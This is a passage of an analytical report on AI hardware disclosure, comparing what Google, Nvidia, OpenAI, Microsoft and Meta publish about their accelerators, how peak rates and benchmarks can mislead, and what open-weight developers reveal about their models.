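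| TPU v3 | 2018 | July 2020 | 2 years | Same paper as TPU v2 |
| TPUv4i | 2020 | June 2021 | 1 year | Growth of Google's networks, about 1.5 times a year |
| TPU v4 | 2020 | April 2023 | 3 years | Eight Google workloads against TPU v3; standard tests against an Nvidia A100 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | June 2026 | 3 years | Peak rates, relative power efficiency, carbon emissions |
| Ironwood | 2025 | June 2026 | 1 year | Same paper as TPU v5p |

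Even the starting dates are uncertain. Google dated TPU v4 to 2020 in the 2023 paper but to 2021 in the 2026 one.

A detailed paper can also leave out a whole component. Since 2017 every training TPU has contained SparseCores, small processors that look up entries in very large tables. Google's ad and search ranking systems depend on such lookups. The diagram of TPU v2 in *The Design Process for Google's Training Chips* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2021) doesn't show SparseCores. Google first disclosed them in the TPU v4 paper, six years after it began using them, and reported that they made recommendation models five to seven times faster while taking up about 5% of the chip. The papers give no reason for the delay, but a plausible one is the value of SparseCores to Google's advertising business.

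In the meantime, outsiders rely on hints. Google's engineers wrote in the TPU v4 paper that the fair comparison for Nvidia's H100 would be a successor to TPU v4, deployed in about 2023 and made with a 4-nanometre process. In *Google Discloses TPUv4 Details*, TechInsights took this as a description of the next TPU, about which Google had so far disclosed nothing.

In the TPU v4 paper, Jouppi and colleagues wrote that Google traditionally waited to publish until a chip was running production work, because the deadline for a prestigious conference makes busy engineers reflect on the design and compare it carefully with others. They added that if Google sold its chips, it might have to publish white papers without peer review "much earlier in the chip lifecycle".

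If so, selling TPUs to outside customers should shorten the lag, but the evidence is weak. Renting them out did not shorten it. Google was already renting TPUs to the public in 2018, and by 2023 it had set aside eight TPU v4 supercomputers for cloud customers, yet the paper on that chip took three years. Ironwood's lag of about a year fits the prediction, but TPUv4i's was just as short in 2021. The Ironwood paper is also a magazine overview without tests on real jobs, which takes less work to prepare. Paying customers mainly need specifications and software tools, which Google can supply without a research paper.

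### What Nvidia leaves out

Nvidia has to explain its chips early because other companies write software for them. It published a white paper on the V100, the first chip of its Volta design, in 2017, and one on its next design, Turing, in 2018, each in the year the chips came out. Its programming guides cover PTX, a language of basic instructions that Nvidia's software translates into the chip's machine code, but they do not fully document the machine code or the timing of each instruction.

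Researchers recover some of the missing details with small test programs. To time an instruction, they run a long chain of copies, each using the result of the one before, then divide the total time by the number of copies. To find the size of a cache, a small fast memory on the chip, they have the program read from scattered addresses in a larger and larger region of memory. The time per read rises sharply once the region no longer fits in the cache.

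Jia, Maggioni and two colleagues at the financial firm Citadel applied these methods to Volta in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Volta GPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (2018). They complained of manufacturers' "reluctance" to disclose low-level details. They worked out how Volta encodes its instructions and found that it divides its registers, the small stores that feed the arithmetic units, into two banks. An instruction that takes all three inputs from the same bank has to wait. Nvidia's compiler produced code with such conflicts, and when the team rewrote the machine code to avoid them, a small matrix multiplication ran 15.4% faster.

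The missing documentation therefore left some customers with slower programs, though Jia and colleagues thought most programmers were better off using Nvidia's ready-made software. They also warned that researchers would have to repeat the work for every new design. *Dissecting the NVidia Turing T4 GPU via Microbenchmarking* (2019) and *Demystifying the Nvidia Ampere Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Instruction-level Analysis* (2022) did so for two later designs. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran, 2025) studied a consumer version of Blackwell.

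In December 2025 two members of that team, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, studied the B200, a Blackwell chip for data centres, in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*. Nvidia had disclosed that the chip has 208 billion transistors on two dies, but not how long its instructions take. They found that the B200's matrix instruction took about 11 clock cycles whatever the size of the matrices. On Hopper, the previous design, the equivalent instruction took 32, 64 or 128 cycles depending on the size. They suggested that Blackwell does more of the arithmetic in parallel, but they did not test this directly.

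Such studies are an imperfect substitute for documentation. The B200 paper lists the chip's 16-bit rate as 965 trillion operations a second in one table and 1,930 trillion in another.

### Why peak rates mislead

Even an accurate peak rate can be misleading, because it depends on the number format. Many chips process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In their abstract, Jouppi and colleagues report that the peak performance of a training TPU rose 100-fold in eight years. That compares TPU v2's 46 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers with Ironwood's 4,614 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Ironwood's 16-bit rate is 2,307 trillion, so the gain in 16-bit arithmetic is about 50-fold, as they acknowledge in the body of the paper. They also claim a 3,600-fold gain for a whole supercomputer, which has 36 times as many chips as before. In 16-bit arithmetic, that gain is about 1,800-fold.

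Nvidia's figures often depend on a second assumption, called sparsity. If two of every four neighbouring weights in a model are zero, recent Nvidia chips can skip the multiplications by zero and double their peak rate. Most models don't have this pattern unless their developers create it. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) point out in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* that Nvidia's specification for its B200 and B300 systems has footnotes about sparsity on the rates for several number formats.

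A reader who misses such a footnote can overestimate training compute by a factor of two. Suppose a specification lists 2,000 trillion operations a second with sparsity, but the chip's true peak for ordinary matrices is 1,000 trillion. A training run that achieves 500 trillion reaches 50% of that true peak. An outsider who applies 50% utilisation to the listed figure will conclude that the run used twice as much compute as it did.

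A chip's peak speed also depends on its clock speed. Nvidia's A100 has a peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 13% above TPU v4's 275 trillion, but only at its fastest clock speed of 1,410 MHz. Google's engineers found that the A100 averaged 1,280 MHz on a standard language task because it slowed down to limit its power use. At that clock speed, its peak is about 283 trillion, only 3% higher than the TPU's.

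Definitions of utilisation also differ. The TPU v4 paper reports that Google's PaLM model used 57.8% of the hardware's peak performance during training. Google's usual figure for the same run is about 46%, which excludes calculations the chips repeated to save memory. Some companies also report the bandwidth of links between chips as the total for both directions, which doubles the figure, while Google counts one direction.

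### What MLPerf and independent tests add

MLPerf is a set of standard tests to which companies submit their own results. For training, it measures how long a system takes to train a given network to a set level of accuracy. A chip with a lower peak rate can be faster on these tests. TPU v4 has a lower peak rate than the A100, but in systems of about 4,100 chips each, it was 15% faster at training BERT and 67% faster at training an image-recognition network.

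MLPerf can also reveal a new chip early. Google entered TPU v4 in July 2020, nearly three years before the paper, and it was 2.7 times as fast as TPU v3, according to a passage of *Ten Lessons* quoted by the Japanese blogger Vengineer (2021). But the results don't show how a chip works, and companies choose which tests to enter and how large a system to use. The British chip company Graphcore entered only two of the five training tests that Jouppi and colleagues compared. The tests can also be unrealistic, as with MLPerf's recommendation model, which had fewer than 2 million weights outside its lookup tables, compared with 137 million in one of Google's production models.

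Buyers therefore benefit from independent tests on their own workloads. Zand and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, compared the B200 with the newer B300, which has 50% more memory. The B200 was 24–27% faster at running a language model with 70 billion parameters and 5.6 times faster on one image-recognition network. The B300 was 21% faster on another image network, based on the Transformer. In its worst image test, the B300 drew 36% of its maximum power, so it must have been idle much of the time. Zand and colleagues suspected that Nvidia's software was not yet well adapted to the B300, but did not run the experiment that would settle the question.

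Software certainly explained another gap. One group of B300s took 2.1 times as long as another group of identical chips to produce the first token of an answer, because the two groups ran different versions of the same program. Even with a complete description of the chip, a reader could not have predicted this difference.

### Why companies disclose more about chips than about models

Programmers need to know a chip's memory sizes, number formats and instructions to write fast software for it. Customers of a language model only send it text, so they don't need to know how many parameters it has. Secrecy also protects a chip less well than a model, because anyone who buys or rents a chip can run timing tests on it. Customers who use a model over the internet can read its answers and measure its speed, but cannot time its individual layers.

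The larger difference is that hardware takes longer to copy. A lab with enough chips could use a published training method in its next model, perhaps within months, but designing, making and deploying an accelerator takes two to three years, according to Jouppi and colleagues' 2026 paper. If a rival had started copying TPU v4 when Google described it in 2023, its version would have been ready in 2025 or 2026, five or six years after Google's. By then Google was using Ironwood, which is eight times as fast as TPU v4 in 16-bit arithmetic. A company that publishes a hardware paper this late therefore gives up very little of its lead.

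Disclosure can still encourage competitors before they know the details. Google says that within four months of the 2016 announcement, Intel had spent billions of dollars buying two start-ups that made chips for neural networks. Several features of TPU v2, including its grid of multipliers and its use of HBM, later became common in other companies' accelerators. Google has an interest in presenting its chip as the one others followed, and those companies may have reached some of these ideas independently.

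Nvidia withholds details that most customers can manage without. It supplies fast libraries for common calculations, and Jia and colleagues believed that Nvidia wrote these with unreleased tools. Google's TPU v4 paper gives the cost of the optical switches only as a share of the whole system's cost, under 5%.

### Whether hardware disclosure has declined

Google's papers on its first TPU, TPU v4 and Ironwood allow a rough comparison over nine years. The table leaves out conference talks, including those on the eighth-generation TPU and OpenAI's own chip.

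| Item | First TPU (2017 paper) | TPU v4 (2023 paper) | Ironwood (2026 paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic units and formats | Given | Given | Given |
| On-chip memory | 28 MiB | 170 MiB | 128 MiB of main working memory |
| Main memory | 8 GiB, 34 GB/s | 32 GiB, 1,200 GB/s | 192 GiB, 7,300 GB/s |
| Links between chips | None needed | 6, at 50 GB/s each | 6, at 100 GB/s each |
| Power | 40 W measured, 75 W maximum | 170 W measured, maximum not given | Only relative to earlier TPUs |
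| Die size | At most half an Intel processor's | Under 600 mm² | Not given |
| Manufacturing process | 28 nm | 7 nm | Not given |
| Transistors | Not given | 22 billion | Not given |
| Instruction set | Main instructions described | Little detail | Length of instructions only |
| Speed on real jobs | Six Google applications | Eight Google applications and MLPerf | Not given |

Google still discloses the figures that someone using the chip would need most, but it gives less detail about power, manufacturing and measured speed than in the first paper. This may be because the 2026 paper is a magazine article covering five generations of chips, and Google could publish a fuller account of Ironwood later. Unlike the first paper, the 2026 paper includes an estimate of carbon emissions per unit of computing.

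The emissions figures are useful because readers can check them. Jouppi and colleagues put TPU v5p's emissions at 265 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per 10¹⁸ operations. They then multiply this by the training compute of GPT-3, which OpenAI had disclosed in 2020:

(3.14 × 10²³) × 265 ÷ 10¹⁸ ≈ 83 million grams, or 83 metric tons.

The paper gives the result as 83 million metric tons, a million times too much.

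There is no clear sign that Nvidia discloses less than it used to. Jia and colleagues complained in 2018 that Nvidia did not disclose low-level details, and Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found in 2025 that instruction timing and cache behaviour were still undocumented. But the company had disclosed the B200 chip's transistor count, memory capacity and number formats.

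## What Hot Chips talks still reveal

Chip designers also explain their hardware at Hot Chips, a yearly conference for engineers. Talks there on AI chips tend to come earlier in a product's life than in the mid-2010s, but they contain less about the models the chips run. In 2017 Google's speaker showed the number of parameters in six neural networks behind Google's products. In August 2026 OpenAI gave detailed specifications of its first chip, Jalapeño, but published test results only for models that anyone can download.

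### How the conference works

Hot Chips holds a day of tutorials followed by two days of talks in late August. To propose a talk, a company submits an abstract of at most two pages. According to Hot Chips' *Call For Contributions* (2026), a committee judges proposals by the chip's performance, innovation, use of advanced technology, potential importance in the market and likely interest to the audience. Hot Chips tells sponsors that sponsorship does not affect which talks are accepted.

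Hot Chips speakers get 30 minutes. The conference publishes their slides and does not require a written paper, though it invites some speakers to write one for the magazine IEEE Micro. The committee therefore chooses talks from short summaries rather than full manuscripts. In this respect, a Hot Chips talk is closer to a lab's technical report than to a peer-reviewed paper.

A company can ask the committee to keep its proposal confidential, so it can submit a chip it has not yet announced. The deadline for 2026 proposals was 8 April, eleven weeks before OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño.

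People who attend can download the slides on the morning of each talk and question the presenters in an online chat. Everyone else can pay for early access or wait. This year's slides and videos are due to become free in mid-December 2026, nearly four months after the talks (Hot Chips, 2026). The wait matters less because reporters publish much of the content immediately. The hardware news site ServeTheHome wrote up several of the 2026 talks slide by slide during the presentations.

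### The AI talks of 2017, 2025 and 2026

The table compares each programme's sessions on AI chips, drawing on Hot Chips' *HC29 (2017)*, Hot Chips (2025) and Hot Chips (2026).

| | 2017 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks in the AI sessions | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Speakers' employers | Wave Computing, Microsoft, Harvard with ARM, KAIST, Google | Marvell, d-Matrix, Huawei, Nvidia, AMD, Google | Meta, Nvidia, Cerebras, Microsoft, SambaNova, Google, OpenAI |
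| Google's subject | First TPU | Ironwood | TPU 8t and 8i |
| Stage of Google's chip | In service for two years | Entered service that year | Announced that year |

AI chips also appeared in other sessions. In 2017 Nvidia presented Volta, Baidu presented a programmable accelerator and Intel presented a processor for machine learning. In 2026 Nvidia, AMD and Intel described new GPUs for AI in a session of their own.

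Two of the five talks in the 2017 AI sessions came from universities, Harvard and South Korea's KAIST. By 2026 every talk in the main programme came from a company, and academics presented posters instead. The cost of a modern AI chip probably explains this more than any change in attitudes to publication.

Google now gives talks much earlier in a chip's life than it used to. It discussed the first TPU only after publishing a paper on it. It discussed Ironwood in August 2025, ten months before the paper on that chip, and its eighth-generation TPUs in the same year it announced them. Start-ups were already giving early talks in 2017. All About Circuits reported that year that the Californian company ThinCI had used its talk to disclose its design for the first time, before shipping any development boards.

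The 2017 TPU talk gave far more information about what the chip was for. Its slides, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), include a table of six networks that made up 95% of the work Google's data centres did with trained neural networks. For each network, the table lists the number of layers, the number of weights (from 5 million to 100 million) and how many requests the TPU processed at a time. Two networks of the simplest type accounted for 61% of the work. Two recurrent networks, which suit speech and text, accounted for 29%, and two image-processing networks for 5%. The table labels the networks only by type, so it does not show which Google products used them.

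According to the slides, Google also had a practical reason for wanting the chip. It had found in 2013 that if people spoke to their phones for three minutes a day, processing the speech on ordinary processors would require two to three times its whole fleet of computers. For one of the six networks, Jouppi and colleagues reported that the TPU handled 225,000 requests a second while answering 99% of them within 7 milliseconds. Competitors could learn from this how quickly Google needed answers. ServeTheHome's accounts of the 2026 talks include no comparable figures from any company for its own language models.

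### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, an inference chip, on 24 June with the chip company Broadcom, which helped turn the design into a physical chip. Jalapeño runs trained models and does not train new ones. OpenAI gave almost no figures at the time but promised a detailed technical report on performance.

The Hot Chips talk followed on 25 August. OpenAI's speakers were Richard Ho, Ravi Narayanaswami and Chris Leary, whose names also appear in the long author list on Google's 2017 slides.

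ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the specifications from the talk:

| Item | One chip | System of 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate in a 4-bit format | 13.4 PFLOP/s (13.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) | 27 EFLOP/s (27 × 10¹⁸) |
| HBM4 capacity | 216 GiB | 432 TiB |
| HBM4 bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | Not given |
| Rated power | 700 W | Not given |
| Links to other chips | 600 GB/s within a group of 128, 200 GB/s beyond it | |

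OpenAI built the design around HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, because memory speed usually limits how fast a language model can write its answer. The chip first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, which is limited by arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. For every token, it must fetch the model's weights from memory, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens.

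Many systems speed up decode with a small draft model that predicts the next few tokens, which the large model checks in a single pass. OpenAI described an example in which seven quick passes of the draft model and one of the large model produce up to eight tokens. The draft model's workload differs from the large model's because it handles few requests at once and has to respond very quickly.

Some companies run prefill and decode on separate chips. OpenAI argued against this because the balance between the stages keeps changing, so some chips would sit idle while still drawing power. The KV cache would also have to cross the network between chips. Each Jalapeño chip runs all the stages and switches off the parts it isn't using.

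OpenAI divided both the processor cores and the HBM into slices and gave each slice of cores fast access to its own slice of memory, which keeps data close to where the chip uses it. A dedicated network inside the chip handles the most common exchanges between cores, and a slower, more flexible one handles the rest. OpenAI also used faster and slower networks between chips. The fastest links are within groups of 128 chips and suit splitting a single calculation among many chips. The wider network of 2,048 chips has a third of that bandwidth and suits a mixture of experts, in which different chips hold different parts of the model.

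OpenAI also gave a timeline. It had a concept for the architecture in late 2024, froze the detailed logic in 2025 and sent the design to the factory late that year, a step called tape-out. Its coding model Codex was running on the chip early in 2026. The company claims nine months from design to tape-out, which is fast, but it counts from the first version of the detailed logic, so the figure covers only the middle of the project. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, counted about 16 months from the first hiring to the tape-out in November 2025. Google's first TPU took 15 months from the start of the project to use in data centres, a stage Jalapeño had not reached by the time of the talk.

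### What OpenAI left out

ServeTheHome's account of the talk does not give the chip's manufacturing process, die size, transistor count, price or production volume. Outsiders published some of these details within a day. Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which OpenAI had invited to its laboratory, reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip with its 3-nanometre N3P process. They also reported that it has one compute die, about as large as a chipmaking machine can print in a single exposure. TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026) named Samsung as the likely supplier of the memory.

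TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* used OpenAI's patent filings to identify the chip's type of arithmetic unit, a grid that holds the model's weights in place while the input flows through it, as in Google's TPUs. A company that wants to patent a design has to publish a description of it, whether or not it gives talks.

Production volume and cost remain vague. Ho told Axios that OpenAI would still need chips from Nvidia, AMD and others, and the company expected only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). Shan and colleagues estimate that most of the production will come at the end of 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its estimates of unit numbers and prices, so competitors who subscribe can learn more than the public.

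Shan and colleagues also reported that the peak rate of 13.4 PFLOP/s is for a revised version of the chip that was still in the factory. OpenAI ran its benchmarks on the first version, which does about a fifth less work per watt. Dividing the measured speeds by the published peak would therefore not give the chip's utilisation, because the two figures are for different versions of the hardware.

The most interesting omission is performance on OpenAI's own frontier models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), posted on the day of the talk, says the chip's advantage "widened further on frontier OpenAI models" but gives no figures. The published results cover OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download.

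Open models are a good choice for a benchmark because other companies have published results for them and outsiders can repeat the tests. But OpenAI also runs its private models on Nvidia hardware, and could have published the ratio between the two chips for those without stating the size of any model. One figure for a private model did come out, when OpenAI's engineers showed Shan and colleagues an internal coding model that took 1.2 milliseconds per token, or about 830 tokens a second. Outsiders can't conclude much about the model from this without knowing how many chips the demonstration used.

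### The comparisons with Nvidia

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis. Each test request had a prompt of roughly 8,000 tokens and an answer of roughly 1,000. The table shows OpenAI's results, with Jalapeño's figure first in each pair and throughput in tokens per second per kilowatt.

| Model and rival chip | Peak throughput | Shortest time per token | Throughput at the rival's shortest time per token |
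|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, GB200 | 85,448 against 44,960 (1.9×) | 0.69 against 1.87 ms | 22,935 against 427 (54×) |
| DeepSeek R1, GB300 | 19,641 against 11,781 (1.7×) | 1.43 against 5.90 ms | 12,258 against 118 (104×) |
| Kimi K2.5, GB300 | 18,195 against 11,862 (1.5×) | 1.44 against 5.48 ms | 6,744 against 120 (56×) |

The ratios in the last column are accurate but easy to misread. A chip can answer a few requests very quickly or many requests at a moderate pace, because it can fetch the weights once for all the requests it processes together. OpenAI calculated these ratios at the rival chip's fastest setting, where that chip's throughput is lowest. On DeepSeek R1, the GB300 at that setting handles 118 tokens a second per kilowatt, which is 1% of its peak throughput. Jalapeño can match that speed at 62% of its own peak throughput, so the ratio exceeds 100. This matters to a customer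 who needs very fast answers and would otherwise have to waste nearly all of the GB300's capacity. For work that can wait, Jalapeño's relevant advantage is a ratio of 1.7.

The choice of unit also matters. OpenAI divided each chip's throughput by the rated power of its package, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying the results by those ratings gives the throughput of a single package. On DeepSeek R1 this comes to

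Jalapeño: 19,641 × 0.7 ≈ 13,700 tokens per second

GB300: 11,781 × 1.4 ≈ 16,500 tokens per second

so the GB300 is 20% faster per package, and on Kimi K2.5 it is 30% faster. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* makes the same point but puts the lead at 20–25%. A GB300 package, however, contains two large dies and Jalapeño's only one, so per die OpenAI's chip is ahead again. Power is a sensible unit for OpenAI because, as Shan and colleagues explain, the company is shorter of electricity than of money or floor space.

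OpenAI compared the chips by their rated power, although it measured no more than 550 watts on Jalapeño in these tests. Package power also leaves out the host processors, the network switches and everything else in the rack. Shan and colleagues put a 128-chip system, with the rack of host computers beside it, at about 160 kilowatts. At their rated 0.7 kilowatts each, the 128 Jalapeño packages account for about 90 kilowatts, or 56% of that. When the analysts compared whole systems by the electricity drawn from the grid, Jalapeño still beat the Blackwell chips in almost all cases, so its lead does not seem to come from the choice of package power.

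OpenAI made the measurements itself. Shan and colleagues watched InferenceX runs in the laboratory and checked that the chip answered school mathematics problems as accurately as Nvidia hardware, but they did not run the full set of benchmarks. They objected that single requests with 8,000-token prompts are easier to tune for than long conversations with an agent, which OpenAI had not shown them.

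They objected mainly to OpenAI's choice of rival. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* pointed out that OpenAI did not test against Nvidia's newer Rubin chip. Rubin also uses HBM4, and the first systems were already reaching customers. Shan and colleagues compared the two chips themselves using figures published in July, and found that Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt and about the same per dollar. The Rubin figures came from CoreWeave, a cloud company, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them.

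In the table, neither chip uses a draft model. OpenAI also ran a DeepSeek R1 comparison that favored the GB300, which predicted several tokens at a time while Jalapeño predicted only one. In that test, Jalapeño's advantage fell from 1.7x to 1.5x in peak throughput and from 3.6x to 2.2x in total response time.

### From bandwidth to bytes per token

One slide in OpenAI's talk seems to offer a way to work out the size of its models. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI said that the bandwidth of 128 chips, if nothing else slowed them down, would allow 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second for each user without a draft model. The total bandwidth is

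128 chips × 15.4 TB/s ≈ 1,970 TB/s, or about 2 PB/s.

Dividing this by the number of tokens gives the amount of data the chips would read for each one:

1,970 TB/s ÷ 2,000 tokens/s ≈ 1 TB per token

1,970 TB/s ÷ 1,000 tokens/s ≈ 2 TB per token.

In a 4-bit format each parameter takes half a byte, so 1–2 TB would hold 2 to 4 trillion parameters. This calculation doesn't show that OpenAI's flagship model is that size.

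OpenAI did not say which real model, if any, it had in mind. The range of 1,000 to 2,000 looks like round numbers chosen for illustration. OpenAI gave the total bandwidth only as "more than" one petabyte a second, and at exactly one petabyte a second the answer falls to between 0.5 and 1 TB.

The data read per token also includes the KV cache, which grows with the length of the conversation, so a smaller model with a very long prompt could require as much reading as a larger model with a short one. In a mixture-of-experts model, the amount read can also vary widely with how busy the system is. A single token uses only the active parameters, but when the chips serve many users at once, different tokens need different experts, and the chips may read most of the model at every step. Even if all the data were weights, the parameter count would depend on the number format. In an 8-bit format,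 1–2 TB holds only 1–2 trillion parameters.

Testing the method on a model of known size shows how far off it can be. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, or roughly 0.5 TB in a 4-bit format, and OpenAI measured a top speed of 694 tokens a second for it. If that run used 32 chips, a setup that Shan and colleagues say the team had working, their combined bandwidth was 493 TB/s. Dividing that by 694 gives 0.71 TB per token, about 40% more than the entire model, even though a mixture of experts like Kimi reads only part of its weights for each token. The chips must therefore have spent much of their time on something other than reading memory. OpenAI acknowledged in the talk that real systems run well below the ceiling.

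The calculation still gives an upper limit, because a chip that produces a token in a known time cannot have read more data than its memory can deliver in that time. To estimate a model's size from that limit, an outsider would need to know the number of chips, the number of users they served at once, the length of the prompts and the number format. OpenAI has disclosed none of these for its flagship models.

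### Google's TPU 8t and 8i

Google spoke just before OpenAI. It designed two eighth-generation chips at once, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. According to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the speaker showed two unlabelled chips, one with six stacks of HBM and one with eight, and asked which was which. The inference chip was the one with eight, because writing text one token at a time requires more memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic.

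Google said it used separate chips for training and inference because unused parts of a chip take up valuable area and some of the power budget, so a chip that did both would be a compromise. OpenAI preferred to put all the stages of inference on one chip, Jalapeño, and let parts of it sit idle. The two positions are compatible because Jalapeño does no training.

The chips also have different networks. For training, Google kept its older layout, a three-dimensional torus, in which each chip connects to its neighbours in a grid whose edges wrap around. A message in a torus may have to cross as many as 16 links. For the 8i, Google introduced a layout called Boardfly, which connects 1,152 chips in 36 groups of 32, and no message has to cross more than seven links. Training moves large blocks of data and can tolerate some delay, but in inference each extra link makes the user wait longer. Google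 said that mixtures of experts had increased the traffic between chips, which was one reason it could no longer improve performance just by adding arithmetic capacity.

A full 8t system, or superpod, has 9,600 chips, 2 petabytes of HBM and a peak of 121 EFLOP/s in a 4-bit format. That works out to about 12.6 PFLOP/s per chip, a little less than Jalapeño. A new network called Virgo can join 134,000 chips, the equivalent of 14 superpods. Outsiders can infer from these figures what size of training run Google wants to be able to support, but not how many chips it has used for any Gemini model.

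Google was unusually frank about failures. It assumes that some chips in a large system will be unreliable. When one fails during training, optical switches, which redirect light from one fibre to another, disconnect it and bring in a spare. Training then resumes from the last saved copy of the model. The new chips also test themselves when idle to find faults early. Google cools them carefully because, by its rule of thumb, the chemical processes that wear out a chip run twice as fast with every rise of 10–15°C.

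Any company that trains on thousands of chips faces the same problem and could copy this approach without knowing anything about Gemini. But ServeTheHome's account includes no failure rate and no results from running a Gemini model on either chip. It includes only a relative figure for the 8t's energy efficiency, about twice Ironwood's.

### Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia

The next table compares OpenAI's disclosures with those of other large companies that design chips for their own data centres, based on ServeTheHome's reports on the 2026 talks.

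| Item | OpenAI Jalapeño | Google TPU 8t | Microsoft Maia 200 | Meta MTIA 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit rate | 13.4 PFLOP/s | 121 EFLOP/s for 9,600 chips | 10 PFLOP/s | 12 PFLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | Not given | 7 TB/s | 9.4 TB/s |
| Rated power | 700 W | Not given | 750 W | Not given |
| Manufacturing process | Not given | Not given | TSMC 3 nm | Not given |
| Die size | Not given | Not given | 820 mm² | Not given |
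| Transistors | Not given | Not given | 140 billion | Not given |

Microsoft disclosed the most about how it makes its chip. It had published a long technical post in January, *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026), and the talk went further. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the chip came close to its theoretical limit when multiplying matrices. On the attention operation it reached 1.65 PFLOP/s, far below the advertised peak of 10, though part of the gap may come from a different number format. Microsoft disclosed the process and die area, which suggests that OpenAI could have given the same facts about its own chip without much risk, especially since it let SemiAnalysis publish them.

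AI accelerators have overtaken ordinary processors as the most common topic of talks at Hot Chips, according to ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Meta described the MTIA 300, which trains the recommendation models that choose posts and videos, and the MTIA 400, which is mainly for inference. Meta also disclosed that the MTIA 300's compute die is made on a 3-nanometre process and its input/output die on a 5-nanometre process.

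Nvidia gave five talks in the main sessions of Hot Chips 2026, including one on the Rubin GPU and one on its companion processor. At the 2025 conference, Nvidia disclosed the GB300's manufacturing process and transistor count, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300* (2025).

### What the designs show about workloads

A chip designed for one company is indirect evidence of what that company needs. In its talk, OpenAI described a typical request as a prompt-processing stage, a draft model and a checking stage with bursts of traffic between experts. OpenAI therefore expects to serve mixtures of experts with the help of draft models, although the GPT-6 Astra card mentions neither. The company also measured the time until the last token of an answer instead of the first, which makes sense for agents because they often have to finish one step before starting the next.

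Sometimes a company publishes a direct fact about a model because it makes the hardware look good. In a post accompanying its talk, Meta (2026) reported that a recommendation model used in its products has 150 billion parameters, and that 40 MTIA 300 chips running it spent 3.9 times less time on communication than a comparable group of GPUs. Meta added that lookup tables can contain more than 99% of the parameters in such models. A rival gains little from knowing the model's size, because it would still lack Meta's data on what people watch and read.

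The scale of a system is weaker evidence. In an outside estimate of what the network could support, Shan and colleagues suggested that linking 2,048 Jalapeño chips would leave room for future models with 10 to 20 trillion parameters, or for prompts of 2 to 4 million tokens. OpenAI settled on the chip's basic architecture in late 2024 but will use the chip mostly from 2027, so the design reflects its engineers' expectations of what future models would need, which may be wrong.

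## Developers that still publish model details

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot still publish a good deal about how they build their models, which made up two of the three in OpenAI's public tests of Jalapeño. Other developers also publish such details, though most of them trail the leading labs. DeepSeek has described the design of its best model about as fully as OpenAI described GPT-3, but has revealed less about the data. Meta, once the best-known open developer, has changed its policy repeatedly since 2024.

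### Degrees of open release

In his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) calls a model "open weights" if anyone can download the trained parameters, and "open source" only if the release also includes the training data and code.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights learns its architecture and parameter count, because software needs details such as the number and width of the layers to run the model. The files don't show how much text the model was trained on, where the text came from or how long training took. For these facts, outsiders depend on what the developer publishes, which may be a short announcement or a long report.

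| Developer and model | What it released | Details it published |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | Weights, short announcement | 675 billion parameters, 41 billion active; 3,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Weights, model card | 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion active; 2.1 million GPU-hours; "trillions" of tokens |
| Alibaba Qwen3 (2025) | Weights, detailed report | Up to 235 billion parameters, 22 billion active; 36 trillion tokens |
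| Moonshot Kimi K2 (2025) | Weights, detailed report | 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion active; 15.5 trillion tokens; training method |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Weights, detailed report | 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion active; 33 trillion tokens; detailed training settings |
| Nvidia Nemotron | Weights, reports, much of the data | Architecture and training method |
| IBM Granite 3.3 (2025) | Weights, code, access to the data for some outsiders | Data sources, compute, energy and cost |
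| Ai2 Olmo 3 (2025) | Weights, data, code, saved copies from during training | Enough to repeat the training |

OpenAI disclosed details about its open-weight model gpt-oss that it withholds for Astra, including the model's layers and training time. Anyone can find the layers by inspecting the public weights, but OpenAI chose to disclose the training time, which the weights don't reveal. It described the training data much more vaguely.

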